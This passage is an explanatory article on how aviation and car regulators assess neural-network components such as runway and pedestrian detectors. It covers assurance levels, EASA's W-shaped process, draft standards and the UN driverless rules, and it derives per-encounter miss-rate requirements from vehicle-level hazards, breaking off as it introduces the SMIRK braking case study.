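# Safety engineering for neural networks in avionics and self-driving cars: requirements, system design and system-level testing

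## How aircraft and cars are shown to be safe, and what neural networks change

Safety engineering for neural networks in aircraft and cars means showing that a vehicle stays acceptably safe when part of its behaviour comes from training on data. A neural network is a large mathematical function built from layers of simple arithmetic. A training algorithm adjusts its internal numbers, called weights, until its outputs fit a set of examples. A learned component is the network plus the data processing it needs. The aviation and car industries had established methods for judging software before learned components arrived, and these methods depend on people being able to read the software.

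One such component is a neural network that finds the runway in camera images. *Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland* (Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo and colleagues, 2021) describes a system built around one, which the Swiss company Daedalean developed and studied with the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). More conventional software uses the network's output to calculate the aircraft's position relative to the runway and smooths it over time. In March 2021 the team tested the system on a Cessna in Florida, flying eighteen approaches over two flights with FAA researchers present. Use on airliners is further off. Airbus' *Computer vision automated landing and embedded AI for tomorrow's cockpits* (2026) presents a similar application, meant for airports without advanced ground equipment, as research that is far from commercial certification.

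The car counterpart is a neural network that finds pedestrians in camera images. It marks where each person is, and other software uses the result to brake or steer. How strictly the car maker has to develop this function depends a good deal on whether there is a driver ready to brake or nobody in the car.

### From a hazard to a line of code in an aircraft

Aviation engineers start by listing the functions of the whole aircraft and working out what would happen if each one stopped or gave wrong output. For the runway finder, Balduzzi and colleagues drew fault trees (diagrams that trace an unwanted event back to the failures that could produce it) for two such failure conditions: the guidance disappears, or is wrong, without any indication. Severity depends on who is flying. Wrong guidance may be a nuisance to a pilot who can see the runway but may crash an aircraft that is landing itself,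 so the project treated pilot assistance and full autonomy as separate cases.

Severity then determines how rare the condition must be. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) gives the scale for large passenger aircraft. It is an advisory circular, which is guidance on one acceptable way to comply with the law. The limits are looser for smaller aircraft. The last column of the table gives the development assurance level, which sets how rigorous development must be.

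| Severity | Typical effect | Allowed average probability per flight hour | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | On the order of 10⁻⁹ or less | A |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people, or a crew too overloaded to rely on | On the order of 10⁻⁷ or less | B |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin, possibly injuries | On the order of 10⁻⁵ or less | C |
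| Minor | Slight loss of margin, slightly more work for the crew | On the order of 10⁻³ or less | D |
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No requirement | E |

The one-in-a-billion figure at the top comes from fairly rough arithmetic. Vertical's *Understanding aircraft system safety assessments*, an article in the aviation trade press, starts from the 1970s, when there were about four accidents per million flight hours worldwide. If a tenth of those came from aircraft systems, the rate for systems was four per ten million hours, and the target became fewer than one per ten million. The International Federation of Airworthiness gives the last step, which divides that allowance among an assumed 100 failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident, leaving one per billion hours for each.

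The FAA guidance does not allow a design in which a single failure could be catastrophic, however unlikely that failure is. If the applicant cannot show that a set of failures is independent, the set counts as a single failure.

Software fits badly into this scheme. A pump wears out at a rate its maker can measure, but a program either contains a mistake or doesn't, and it will repeat any mistake whenever the same conditions recur. The FAA also acknowledges that no one can test a complex system in all its states. Regulators therefore accept development assurance instead of a measured failure rate. Development assurance is planned, systematic work that gives adequate confidence that developers have found and corrected the errors in requirements, design and implementation. Regulators expect more of this work when the possible effects of an error are worse. Most of the trouble with neural networks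 starts with this reliance on rigorous development instead of measurement.

Two documents set out most of that work. SAE International's *Guidelines for Development of Civil Aircraft and Systems* (ARP4754B, 2023) covers the aircraft and its systems. Engineers follow it to develop systems from aircraft functions, check that the requirements are right (validation) and check that the design meets them (verification). For software, it refers them to DO-178C, from the American and European avionics standards bodies RTCA and EUROCAE.

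Holloway points out in *Towards Understanding the DO-178C / ED-12C Assurance Case*, a NASA paper, that DO-178C takes the safety requirements as given and deals only with whether the software satisfies them. The standard's unstated reasoning is that if the requirements include everything needed for safety, software that satisfies them is safe.

Developers refine high-level requirements into low-level ones that are detailed enough to code from, then write the code and test it against the requirements. They keep trace links in both directions, so an inspector can go from a line of code to the requirement it serves, or from a requirement to its code and tests. Then they measure structural coverage, which is how much of the code those tests ran, because code that no test reached may do something the requirements don't call for.

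According to Holloway, the coverage required depends on the level. Level D requires none. At Level C, the tests must run every statement at least once, and at Level B every decision must also evaluate to both true and false. Level A adds modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), where the tests show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Suppose a program sounds a warning if the aircraft is low and the landing gear is up. One test, low with the gear up, runs every statement. Adding a second test in which the warning stays silent covers both outcomes of the decision. MC/DC needs three tests: low with the gear up, high with the gear up, and low with the gear down. Each extra test exercises behaviour that the earlier ones missed.

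### From a hazard to a safety goal in a car

Car makers work to ISO 26262, the international standard for functional safety, which covers hazards caused by malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. They rate each hazard on severity (how bad the injuries could be), exposure (how likely the car is to be in a situation where the hazard matters) and controllability (how well the driver could still prevent harm). These ratings combine into an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) from A to D, with D the strictest, according to *Safely Entering the Deep* (Borg, Englund and colleagues, 2018), a literature review and workshop study with the Swedish car industry. Hazards rated below A need only normal quality management.

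The standard's lookup table is equivalent to adding the ratings for severity (1 to 3), exposure (1 to 4) and controllability (1 to 3, with 3 the hardest to control). A total of 10 gives ASIL D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. As an illustration, a car's failure to brake for someone crossing a city street might be rated 3 for severity, because the person may die, and 4 for exposure, because people often cross city streets. If nearly every driver would brake anyway, controllability is 1 and the hazard is ASIL B. Without a driver, controllability rises to 3 and the same hazard is ASIL D.

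Engineers then write a safety goal for the hazard. This is a top-level requirement on the vehicle, such as "the car shall brake for a pedestrian in its path". The system, hardware and software requirements derived from the goal inherit its ASIL. ISO 26262 sets numerical targets only for random hardware faults, so there is no equivalent of aviation's one-in-a-billion figure for the function as a whole.

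Now suppose the network misses a person in a dark coat at dusk. The camera and computer work, and the code runs as written. Nothing has malfunctioned, so on a strict reading the event falls outside ISO 26262. This is a performance insufficiency, a hazard that arises without a malfunction because the function as designed is not good enough for the situation. Systems without neural networks have this problem too (a radar-based braking system can react to a harmless metal object at the roadside), but neural networks made it a central one.

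ISO 21448, "Safety of the intended functionality", published in full in 2022, fills the gap. Engineers who apply it look for triggering conditions, which are circumstances, such as low sun or unusual clothing, in which the function falls short. They sort driving scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous, and try to reduce the number of hazardous ones. They address the known hazardous scenarios by redesigning the system or restricting where the car may drive. They have to discover the unknown ones first, and checking the software against its requirements will not reveal them.

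Aviation has no separate standard of this kind. The FAA defines a failure condition to include the effects of development errors as well as failures, so the ordinary safety process already covers poor design. This works as long as developers can find and correct the errors.

### What a neural network breaks

In April 2021, SAE International published *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems*, a "statement of concerns" numbered AIR6988 (ER-022 in EUROCAE's series). It examines whether existing software, hardware and system standards are compatible with the way engineers develop machine learning. Warwick's Aviation Week article, *Standards Developers Identify Concerns, Next Steps For Certifying AI*, reported the conclusion that these standards are inadequate and the industry will need new means of compliance. This conclusion is more believable because the joint committee behind the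 statement includes manufacturers, who would have had an easier time if the old standards had sufficed. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, write that both the FAA and its European counterpart, EASA, have endorsed the concerns, and rules and guidance specific to AI have begun to follow.

Traceability is the clearest example. The program that runs a network is short, mostly loops of multiplication and addition, and would be much the same whether the network detected runways or cats. The weights, of which there may be hundreds of millions, determine what it detects. Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2022), in *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*, went through DO-178C objective by objective for a network that engineers train in advance and then freeze. They concluded that nobody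 can in practice map the weights to the functions they implement, so an inspector cannot trace an individual weight to a requirement.

Structural coverage also fails for neural networks, because it is too easy to achieve. Any image passes through every layer, and Dmitriev and colleagues cite a test in which one randomly picked input reached 100% code coverage. With the landing-gear warning, a missing test pointed to a behaviour nobody had examined. With a neural network, the first test can reach full coverage without showing how the network behaves in fog. Cars have the same problem, since ISO 26262 also calls for MC/DC at ASIL D, according to NASA's software handbook. Borg and colleagues judged source code review and exhaustive coverage testing inapplicable to deep networks.

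How much this matters depends on the level. Dmitriev and colleagues propose treating the trained network as a set of low-level requirements from which programmers write the code. At Level D, the objectives for low-level requirements and structural coverage don't apply, so a network can meet the existing standard. The argument is sound but relies on a technicality, because the network is no easier to read than before and Level D has no objective that would reveal this. These exemptions end at Level C, which has 62 DO-178C objectives compared with 26 at Level D, according to Rapita Systems, a vendor of testing tools. *Runway Sign Classifier* (2023), a case study of a network for airport signs, works through the Level C objectives and encounters the traceability problem again, with no relevant metric for coverage of the network. *Neural Networks for Safety-Critical Applications* (2017) had proposed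 tracing individual neurons to features of the input and giving up MC/DC. That helps only where a neuron corresponds to one recognisable feature, and many do not.

Training data causes a different problem because it acts as part of the specification. A written requirement may say that the system shall detect pedestrians within fifty metres, but the people who labelled the pictures decided, one picture at a time, whether a child on a scooter or someone bent over a pram counts as a pedestrian. Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work for two helicopter makers and an avionics supplier, describe intended behaviour as emerging implicitly from training and not from "shall" statements. Gaps in the data therefore leave the specification incomplete. If no training picture shows a runway under snow, the network will still produce an output for one, but the data contains no example of the correct output.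 Holloway's argument from correct software to safe software depends on having a complete set of requirements at the start, and part of this set exists only as labelled pictures.

An avionics programmer who found a routine giving a wrong answer once in ten thousand calls would fix it. For a neural network, one wrong frame in ten thousand might be a very good result, and retraining to remove that error may produce another somewhere else. At an illustrative thirty frames a second, that rate means about eleven wrong frames an hour, against a target of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. The comparison isn't quite fair, since one wrong frame is not a crash and tracking software can reject an implausible position. If errors were independent, three wrong frames in a row would occur about once in nine million hours. But errors cluster, because glare that spoils one frame usually spoils the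 next, so Balduzzi and colleagues included the persistence of errors over time in their safety assessment.

The industry has not quite settled on how to describe the safety of machine learning. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a slide presentation on the standard their joint committee was drafting, includes the line "safety in ML is synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance". The same slide describes a deployed model as either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified, which is how engineers describe ordinary software. Both descriptions can be true only if "correct" means "within the agreed error rate", and somebody then has to determine what rate the rest of the vehicle can tolerate.

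Should engineers try to prove properties of the network itself, such as local robustness, meaning that its output changes little or not at all for any input within a stated small distance of a given one? Or should they accept that nobody can fully understand the network and that it will sometimes be wrong, and focus on specifying and testing a surrounding system that contains its errors?

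## Finding the rules that apply and the evidence they ask for

In December 2026, a company seeking approval for a neural network in an aircraft has to work mostly from drafts. In the European Union, a company that wants to sell a driverless car must meet binding rules, while in the United States it can put one on the road without any federal approval of the driving software. These regimes mostly require records of how the company worked, what it tested and what happened afterwards, and none uses a proof about the network as the main evidence.

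### The aviation documents and their status

EASA's concept paper on machine learning gives the most detailed account of what a European applicant will have to produce. Issue 02 (March 2024) lists objectives and, for many of them, the methods the agency expects to accept. The paper is not law, and EASA describes it as neither definitive nor detailed guidance. But the agency can apply parts of it to a single project through a certification review item, a formal record of how regulator and applicant will handle something the rules don't cover.

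Issue 02 covers AI that assists a person (Level 1) and AI that acts under a person's oversight (Level 2). These levels describe how much the human still decides and are separate from the development assurance levels A to E. Proposed Issue 03, which EASA (2026) released for comment in June, adds Level 3, where the human may be remote or absent. It also adds reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and symbolic AI (explicit rules and logic). Comments closed on 12 August, and in early December EASA still listed the issue as proposed.

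EASA's proposed regulatory text is Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, which contains general specifications for trustworthy AI at Levels 1 and 2. EASA wrote it in response to the requirements for high-risk systems in the EU's AI Act. The Act applies to aircraft through Article 108, which amends the EU's basic aviation regulation (EASA, 2026). Public comments on the NPA closed in March 2026. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported in September that EASA had not yet responded.

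Even if the NPA is adopted, a second proposal has to add the general specifications to the rules for each area of aviation. *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reports that EASA planned that proposal for 2026. This could take a while, because EASA's terms of reference list rules on aircrew, air traffic controllers, drone airspace and aerodromes, among others.

The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) is a plan, not a standard that applicants can comply with. It separates learned AI, which engineers train and then freeze, from learning AI, which keeps changing in service. It favours starting with low-risk uses and relying on industry standards for much of the detail. In August 2025 the FAA held a technical meeting where the SAE and EUROCAE committee presented its draft standard. Without a settled standard, an American applicant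 has to agree with the FAA on what evidence is sufficient for each project.

### The W-shaped process

Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V. They work down the left side from requirements to design to code, then up the right side through tests of the code, the subsystem and the whole system. EASA's process for learned components joins two Vs into a W. In the first V, engineers specify, train and check the network on their development computers. In the second, they turn it into software or hardware for the aircraft and check it again there.

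For the runway finder, the applicant would start with a plan and a set of requirements, such as how accurate the position must be and how the component should detect images unlike those it learned from. EASA also asks for the component's operational design domain (ODD), the stated conditions in which it is meant to work. These include camera image properties such as brightness, contrast and blur from vibration. The ODD may be narrower than the conditions the aircraft flies in, if the network performs well enough in only some of them. The data must also meet requirements on origin, accuracy, labelling and completeness. Some requirements emerge only during data preparation or training, and the applicant has to send these to the safety engineers in case they change the safety assessment.

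In the data phase, the team collects, labels and cleans the images, then divides them into a training set, a validation set for choosing between versions of the network, and a test set that shares no image with the other two. The applicant has to trace every data set back to its source and show that each operation on it is reproducible. This restores part of the traceability lost with neural networks, because an inspector can connect an image to a data requirement, and that requirement to the conditions in which the aircraft will fly.

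Before training, the applicant records the network's architecture, the training method and the performance it expects. It also confirms that the network will not go on learning in service, which EASA does not accept at present. One objective at this stage is very hard to meet. The applicant should give a generalisation bound, a limit on how much the error rate in operation can differ from the error rate in development. If G is that gap, ε the largest gap the applicant will tolerate and δ the accepted chance of being wrong, the claim is that P(G < ε) > 1 − δ. A classic result that EASA quotes gives this limit:

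G < √[(d · ln(2N/d) + ln(1/δ)) / N]

Here N is the number of training examples and d, the VC dimension, measures how complicated a pattern this type of network can fit. Suppose d is 10 million and the team has 100 million images. The gap could then be as large as 55 percentage points, which is too loose a limit to be useful. Getting the limit below one point would take more than a trillion images.

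EASA acknowledges that such bounds are often too loose for neural networks and points to bounds computed from a large test set, which don't depend on the network's complexity. With 100,000 independent test images, a standard inequality places the true error rate within about half a percentage point of the measured one, with 99% confidence. But consecutive frames from one landing approach are not independent, so collecting that many independent images would take a great many approaches.

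After training, the team documents the run and gives evidence that it could reproduce the result. It then measures the network's performance on the test set and passes the results to the safety engineers. It also tests the network against its requirements, with disturbances such as sensor noise and in adverse conditions such as fog. If the network falls short, the team goes back to the data or the training. If the engineers adapt the network to its failures on certain test images, they can no longer treat those images as unseen and may have to assemble a new test set. For the runway finder, this could mean more flights.

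The second V begins when engineers freeze the network, convert it to a format the aircraft's computer can run and develop the software under DO-178C. Graphics processors are a problem at this stage because existing hardware guidance does not account for their complex internal timing. Conversion can also change the arithmetic slightly, so the team runs the test set again, explains any difference from the earlier result and then tests the component with the real sensors. EASA expects mathematical proof to help show that conversion preserved the network's properties.

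Finally, the applicant reviews the verification. The tests have to cover all the requirements and every pair of ODD parameters, such as low sun and a wet runway. This is the nearest equivalent to structural coverage, and it is a better measure for a neural network because it measures coverage of conditions outside the aircraft rather than lines of code. The tests can still miss combinations of three conditions, and they can't cover a condition that nobody listed in the ODD.

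### The draft standard and its level C ceiling

ED-324, an industry standard that SAE will publish as ARP6983, is meant to supply the agreed methods needed to meet EASA's objectives. It uses the same W-shaped process. *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator* (2025), a paper on hardware for running neural networks, anticipates that regulators will recognise the standard as a means of compliance, so applicants who follow it will have met the rules.

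In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE had a target of June 2026 for the standard and were working through about 1,800 comments from a first ballot. EUROCAE's committee page, *WG-114*, now gives a target of 31 December 2026, still lists the document as a draft, and shows a meeting scheduled for 7 December. Supporting material, including worked use cases, is due by mid-2027, so early users may have to work without examples.

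The first issue covers only supervised learning, where the network learns from labelled examples, and only training that ends before deployment. It goes no higher than development assurance level C, a limit that SAE International and EUROCAE described as a precaution against the uncertainties of a new technology. Level C corresponds to major failures, so a runway finder that helps a pilot who can see the runway might qualify, but it would not if safety depended on the network alone and an undetected error could crash the aircraft.

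There is a way around this. The committee's slides apply the ceiling to the individual hardware or software item, and aviation practice lets engineers assign an item a lower level when independent parts protect the aircraft from its errors. A company can therefore still aim at a critical function by surrounding the network with conventional equipment. It can't get there under this standard by proving more about the network, however good the proof. (For unsupervised learning, which uses unlabelled data, EASA sets the limit lower still, at level D.)

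### Cars: management systems and safety cases

In June 2026 the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted two texts on automated driving systems, which perform the whole driving task while they are switched on. They have much the same content but different legal force. UN Regulation No. 185 belongs to a 1958 agreement under which participating countries approve vehicle types before sale and recognise each other's approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 belongs to a 1998 agreement whose parties include the United States and China, and it does not bind manufacturers until a country puts it into national law.

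Regulation 185 seems likely to enter into force in early 2027, because the 1958 agreement gives countries six months to object to a new regulation. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reported that the rules would enter into force in roughly a month, which is probably too early for this regulation.

Manufacturers need a safety management system, meaning their own arrangements for finding and controlling risks throughout the product's life. Auditors examine these arrangements. Manufacturers also need a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that the product is acceptably safe for a stated use. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a page in an online catalogue of vehicle regulations, summarises the global text as requiring evidence from simulation, test tracks and real roads. After approval, manufacturers monitor their vehicles and report on them. According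 to a session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*, the Japanese co-chair told the forum that the texts rely more on these elements than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria.

This approach deliberately differs from the rules for driver assistance. UN Regulation No. 152, on automatic emergency braking, sets fixed track tests at stated speeds, including tests with a pedestrian target. Fixed tests are workable for one manoeuvre with a driver as backup. For a car that does all the driving, they would cover a tiny part of the situations it will meet, and manufacturers could tune their systems to pass them.

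Under the January 2026 draft of the UNECE's global regulation, an automated driving system must drive no worse than a competent and careful person would, as Connected Automated Driving reports in *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. This is stricter than matching average crash statistics, which include drunk, tired and distracted drivers. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's briefing, notes that the regulation does not prescribe a single performance metric, so somebody has to decide what a competent and careful driver would have managed when, for example, a child ran out from between parked vans.

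Draft guidance from spring 2026, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, shows how an assessor might test such claims. Assessors choose scenarios for confirmatory tests partly from the safety case, and may test at or beyond the edge of the ODD. If the system is involved in a collision during testing, the manufacturer must find the root cause and, if the system contributed, show before approval that it has dealt with the cause. The draft no longer refers to statistical methods for deciding how many scenarios to use in certain tests of the fallback response, and instead leaves manufacturers to justify the number. This gives manufacturers flexibility but makes it easier for a weak safety case to pass.

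The texts have gaps. In September 2026 the UK listed requirements in Regulation 185 that have no matching assessment provision, and assessment provisions that match no requirement, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Japan has asked for work on end-to-end systems, in which a single AI model handles everything from perception to decisions, because investigators may struggle to find the cause of an accident. The Netherlands has proposed an AI management system covering data, training and changes to models. Companies would not need AI tests for each product or a new approval for each model update, which would suit those that retrain often. Whether this would suit everyone else depends on how well an audit of a company's procedures can detect a bad update, and the proposal gives little reason to think it can do so reliably.

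The EU acted before the UN with the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which sets binding procedures and technical specifications for approving the automated driving systems of fully automated vehicles. China's representative told the UN working party in January that the country had prepared a national regulation based on the draft global text, with more detailed provisions of its own.

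### Voluntary standards and the American route

Three newer documents help manufacturers build the evidence, though none is law in itself. ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) extends the approach of ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to AI components. It calls for safety requirements on the component, a managed life cycle for its data sets and an argument that the result is safe enough. It is a publicly available specification, which means it is not yet a full ISO standard. ISO/TS 5083 (2025) covers the whole automated vehicle, from design through testing to operation. UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, lists the topics a safety case must address, including machine learning. It also calls for independent assessment but sets no pass mark for driving performance.

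A European approval authority can expect evidence of this kind, but an American manufacturer can ignore all three documents. Under US federal law, manufacturers certify their own vehicles against the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) does not approve vehicles before sale. The standards cover things like brakes, lights and crash protection, but include no general test of whether an automated system drives safely.

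NHTSA, the federal regulator, checks self-driving cars after they are on the road. It requires companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving, investigates suspected defects and can order a recall. A recall of driving software often means updating it across the fleet, and Waymo has issued several such recalls. States can act earlier because they control the use of their roads. California requires separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one and public deployment, and it can suspend them. Some other states require much less.

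US practice may move somewhat closer to the UN model. In January 2026 the US representative said the country intended to publish the draft global regulation for public comment. According to GlobalAutoRegs, NHTSA has also started updating its voluntary guidance, with safety cases and safety management systems among the proposed topics, and will take comments until at least July 2027.

### Approval first or correction afterwards

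Aviation regulators want to see the evidence before an aircraft carries passengers. Reviewing it beforehand can catch a missing requirement, test images that were also used in training, or a combination of two conditions that nobody tested. This takes years as well as money. The joint aviation committee was formed in 2019, and its main standard is still a draft. If the function would have prevented accidents, those accidents can still happen during the delay. A review is also unlikely to catch conditions that neither the applicant nor the regulator has thought of.

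Real traffic supplies those conditions without anyone having to stage them, which is the best argument for the American approach. The people nearby when a defect first appears bear the risk. Correction works reasonably well for frequent, mild errors, such as stopping in awkward places, because reports build up quickly and one update can fix every car. It works badly for rare, deadly errors. American drivers average roughly one death per 100 million miles, a distance that would take a fleet driving a million miles a week about two years to cover. An airliner defect could kill hundreds of people the first time it appeared, so aviation can't depend on learning this way, even though it too corrects its aircraft in service.

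The UN approach combines a review before sale with monitoring afterwards, and manufacturers pay for both. Together they should catch more than either would alone. The weakness is that two authorities, given the same safety case, may disagree about whether the driver is competent and careful enough. The UN working party has set up workshops to compare interpretations, the first in October 2026. I expect most manufacturers to get more useful detail from these workshops and the guidance document submitted in November than from the regulation itself.

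| Function | Binding rules | Drafts and voluntary standards | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runway finder assisting a pilot who can see the runway (level C or below) | Existing airworthiness rules, with terms agreed for the project | EASA concept paper, NPA 2025-07, ED-324/ARP6983 | Safety assessment and records of the W-shaped process |
| Runway finder in a system that lands the aircraft (level A function) | Existing airworthiness rules, with terms agreed for the project | EASA concept paper; ED-324/ARP6983 only for items at level C or below | Records of the W-shaped process, plus evidence that independent parts contain the network's errors |
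| Automatic braking for pedestrians, with a driver, in Europe | UN Regulation No. 152 | ISO 26262, ISO 21448, ISO/PAS 8800 | Fixed track tests, hazard analysis, evidence on data and training |
| Driverless taxi in the EU | Regulation (EU) 2022/1426; UN Regulation No. 185 where it applies | ISO/PAS 8800, ISO/TS 5083, UL 4600 | Audited safety management system, safety case, tests in simulation and on tracks and roads, in-service reports |
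| Driverless taxi in California | Federal vehicle standards, crash reporting and recall law; state permits | UL 4600, ISO/PAS 8800, ISO/TS 5083, NHTSA guidance | Self-certification, permit applications, crash reports, recall filings |

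## Turning hazards into requirements for the network

None of these rules specifies how often a network may miss a pedestrian. The company has to derive that limit from a hazard at the level of the whole vehicle and state it as a number that somebody can check.

The requirement "the network shall detect all pedestrians" is useless because any real network will miss someone, probably early in testing, and people will then have to decide informally which misses to overlook. It also leaves out most of what a tester needs to know, such as whether the network must detect a person half hidden behind a van or someone on the pavement 200 metres away, and whether a detection half a second before impact counts as a success.

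A testable version might read: "In daylight and dry weather, at up to 50 km/h, the network shall recognise a person in the car's path early enough for the car to stop, with fewer than one failure per 100,000 encounters." It still needs to define "person" and "path" and state how confident the tester must be in the result. It also needs a limit on false alarms, because a network that reported a person in every frame would otherwise pass.

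### From a tolerable rate to a miss probability

The one in 100,000 comes from working down from the vehicle. The hazard is that the car fails to brake for a person in its path. As an illustration, suppose the company decides that it can tolerate this once in ten million hours of driving. It then needs the exposure, meaning how often the car has to brake for a pedestrian at all. If that happens once in a hundred hours, ten million hours contain 100,000 encounters, and only one of them may go wrong:

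permitted miss probability per encounter = tolerable rate ÷ encounter rate = 10⁻⁷ ÷ 10⁻² = 10⁻⁵

The acceptable chance of a miss depends on exposure as much as on the tolerable rate. A taxi in a city centre might brake for a pedestrian every hour, so the same tolerable rate would allow only one miss in ten million encounters. A network that was just good enough for the first car would miss pedestrians a hundred times too often for the taxi.

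This budget covers everything that could stop the car from braking, including the camera, the planning software and the brakes. If the engineers give the network half the budget, it may miss at most one encounter in 200,000. No formula determines the split, but it makes sense to give the largest share to the part that is hardest to improve, usually the network. To keep the numbers simple, the network gets the whole budget from here on. The same division works for the runway finder, with landing approaches in place of encounters.

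In *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis*, Vaicenavicius, Wiklund and colleagues (2020) do this calculation for a car that brakes for stationary objects on a straight road. Their target is less than one collision per 100,000 km. If the car encounters less than one object per 100 km, it may miss at most one in 1,000. They also combine the uncertainties, so a team that is 99% sure of the object rate and 99% sure of the miss probability can be at least 98% sure of the collision rate.

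### Why a score for single images is not enough

Developers usually measure a network on single images, and the calculation tends to go wrong because this score doesn't measure how errors are correlated between frames. Suppose the network misses the pedestrian in 7% of frames, and the car fails to brake only if the network misses ten frames in a row. If the errors are independent, the probability of this is 0.07¹⁰, or about 3 in a trillion, which is millions of times better than required. If the errors are fully correlated, so that a person missed in one frame is missed in all of them, the probability is 7%, which is 7,000 times worse than required.

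The network can fail the requirement even if misses are only weakly correlated. Let q be the probability that another miss follows a miss. The chance of missing ten given frames in a row is then 0.07 × q⁹, which stays below one in 100,000 only if q is less than about 0.37. At q = 0.5, the network misses about 14 times as many encounters as the requirement allows.

Errors in successive frames are usually correlated, as with glare in the runway camera. According to *Vehicular Multi-object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* (2019), the chance of detecting an object depends mainly on lasting features of the object and its surroundings. Suppose the network never recognises one person in 10,000, perhaps because of unusual clothing. Its frame miss rate rises only from 7% to 7.01%, which nobody would notice, but the failures to detect these people alone amount to ten times the permitted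 budget.

Vaicenavicius and colleagues deal with this by assuming nothing about how errors depend on each other. The probability of missing every frame can't be higher than the probability of missing the easiest one, so they use the easiest frame's probability as the upper bound. This is safe but very demanding. In the pedestrian example, the network would have to miss no more than one frame in 100,000 at the distance where it performs best.

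Measuring runs of consecutive misses is usually more practical. *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) describes simulations of a car following another vehicle. Collisions became less common as the car's detection rate rose to about 75%. Above that, detecting the vehicle more often made no difference, while the length of the gaps between detections had a much larger effect.

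In *The missing link*, Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021) calculate the probability of a crash caused by a network failing to detect a stopped car ahead using lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. They multiply the probability of meeting this situation, the probability of a dangerous series of misses in it, and the probability that such a series ends in a crash. The car's software keeps tracking an object until the network has missed it in nine consecutive frames. According to their simulation, losing the object for another five frames, or about half a second, could then be enough for a crash. A crash therefore requires at least fourteen missed frames, in an approach that lasts up to 55.

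In ordinary scenes, the network missed the car ahead in 5.2% of 1,479 test frames. Salay and colleagues raised this to 6.7% to allow for sampling error, which gives a dangerous series of misses in about one in 87,000 encounters. They had only 67 frames of crowded scenes, so they had to assume a miss rate of 11% there, which gives a dangerous series in about one in 500 encounters. Crowded scenes make up around 4% of encounters but contribute almost 90% of the calculated risk. Most of that contribution comes from the small sample, since the measured miss rate was slightly lower in crowded scenes than in ordinary ones. Testing a few hundred more crowded frames might therefore reduce the calculated risk more than improving the network would.

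The final figure for this hazard is a probability of 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ per frame, or about one crash every 125 hours at ten frames a second. It is an upper limit based on pessimistic assumptions, such as a stopped car at every junction. But it also assumes that misses are independent, which Salay and colleagues themselves doubt for unusual-looking cars.

The requirement should therefore apply to each encounter. Frame scores are still useful for comparing versions of a network, and they can support a claim about encounters if the team has also measured how misses cluster.

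### A worked example with stop signs

The final draft of ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), has a clause on deriving safety requirements, including metrics and thresholds. *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025), published by the British Standards Institution (BSI) in January 2025, gives an example of applying the standard to a network that finds road signs in camera images.

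The example starts in the right place, with the number of stop signs the vehicle may miss in 1,000 miles. Dividing by the number of signs it will pass gives the permitted probability of missing any one sign. The designer then decides how many frames of each sign the system must detect, and how far away, given the car's speed and its braking on a bad road. Hawkins arrives at three requirements for the network:

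- It must detect a stop sign on the car's route in 95% of frames where the sign is within 80 metres.
- It must avoid reporting a stop sign that isn't there in more than 99% of frames (the wording is ambiguous, but this seems to be the meaning).
- It must place signs within 1.2 metres of their true position.

Hawkins gives no figure for the permitted misses per 1,000 miles, so readers can't check how that limit leads to the 95% figure. The omission is forgivable in a teaching example, but deriving the percentage is the hardest step. The false-alarm limit also leaves the rest of the car with many false signs to handle. At ten frames a second, one false sign in a hundred frames means one every ten seconds.

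The example then replaces all three requirements with a single requirement that the network achieve a mean average precision (mAP) of at least 0.90. This score, from 0 to 1, combines how many signs the network finds, how many of its reports are correct and how well its boxes fit the signs. The network has to reach 0.90 across stated ranges of rain, fog, glare, ambient light, sign obstruction and sign damage.

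A score of 0.90 doesn't guarantee detection in 95% of frames. Average precision is the area under a curve that plots the share of reports that are correct against the share of signs found. A network that never raises a false alarm but finds only 90% of signs can score 0.90 with twice the permitted misses. Hawkins notes that developers must justify the threshold against the three original requirements, which they couldn't do here from the score alone.

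The chosen network kept its score of 0.90 up to a haze level of 0.5. This is the only test result in the example, and it came from DeepCert, a method that combines testing with formal verification. Hawkins reports no result for the 95% requirement, and doesn't relate a haze of 0.5 to the "low", "medium" and "high" fog in the specification. The result doesn't show whether the network meets the stated aim of spotting stop signs in fog at least as well as a competent human driver.

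### SMIRK, a braking system with published results

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) gives a much fuller account, and its requirements, data, software and results are all open to inspection. SMIRK is a pedestrian emergency braking system that exists only in a driving simulator. Its operating conditions are deliberately easy: a country road in clear daylight, a top speed of 70 km/h, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian.

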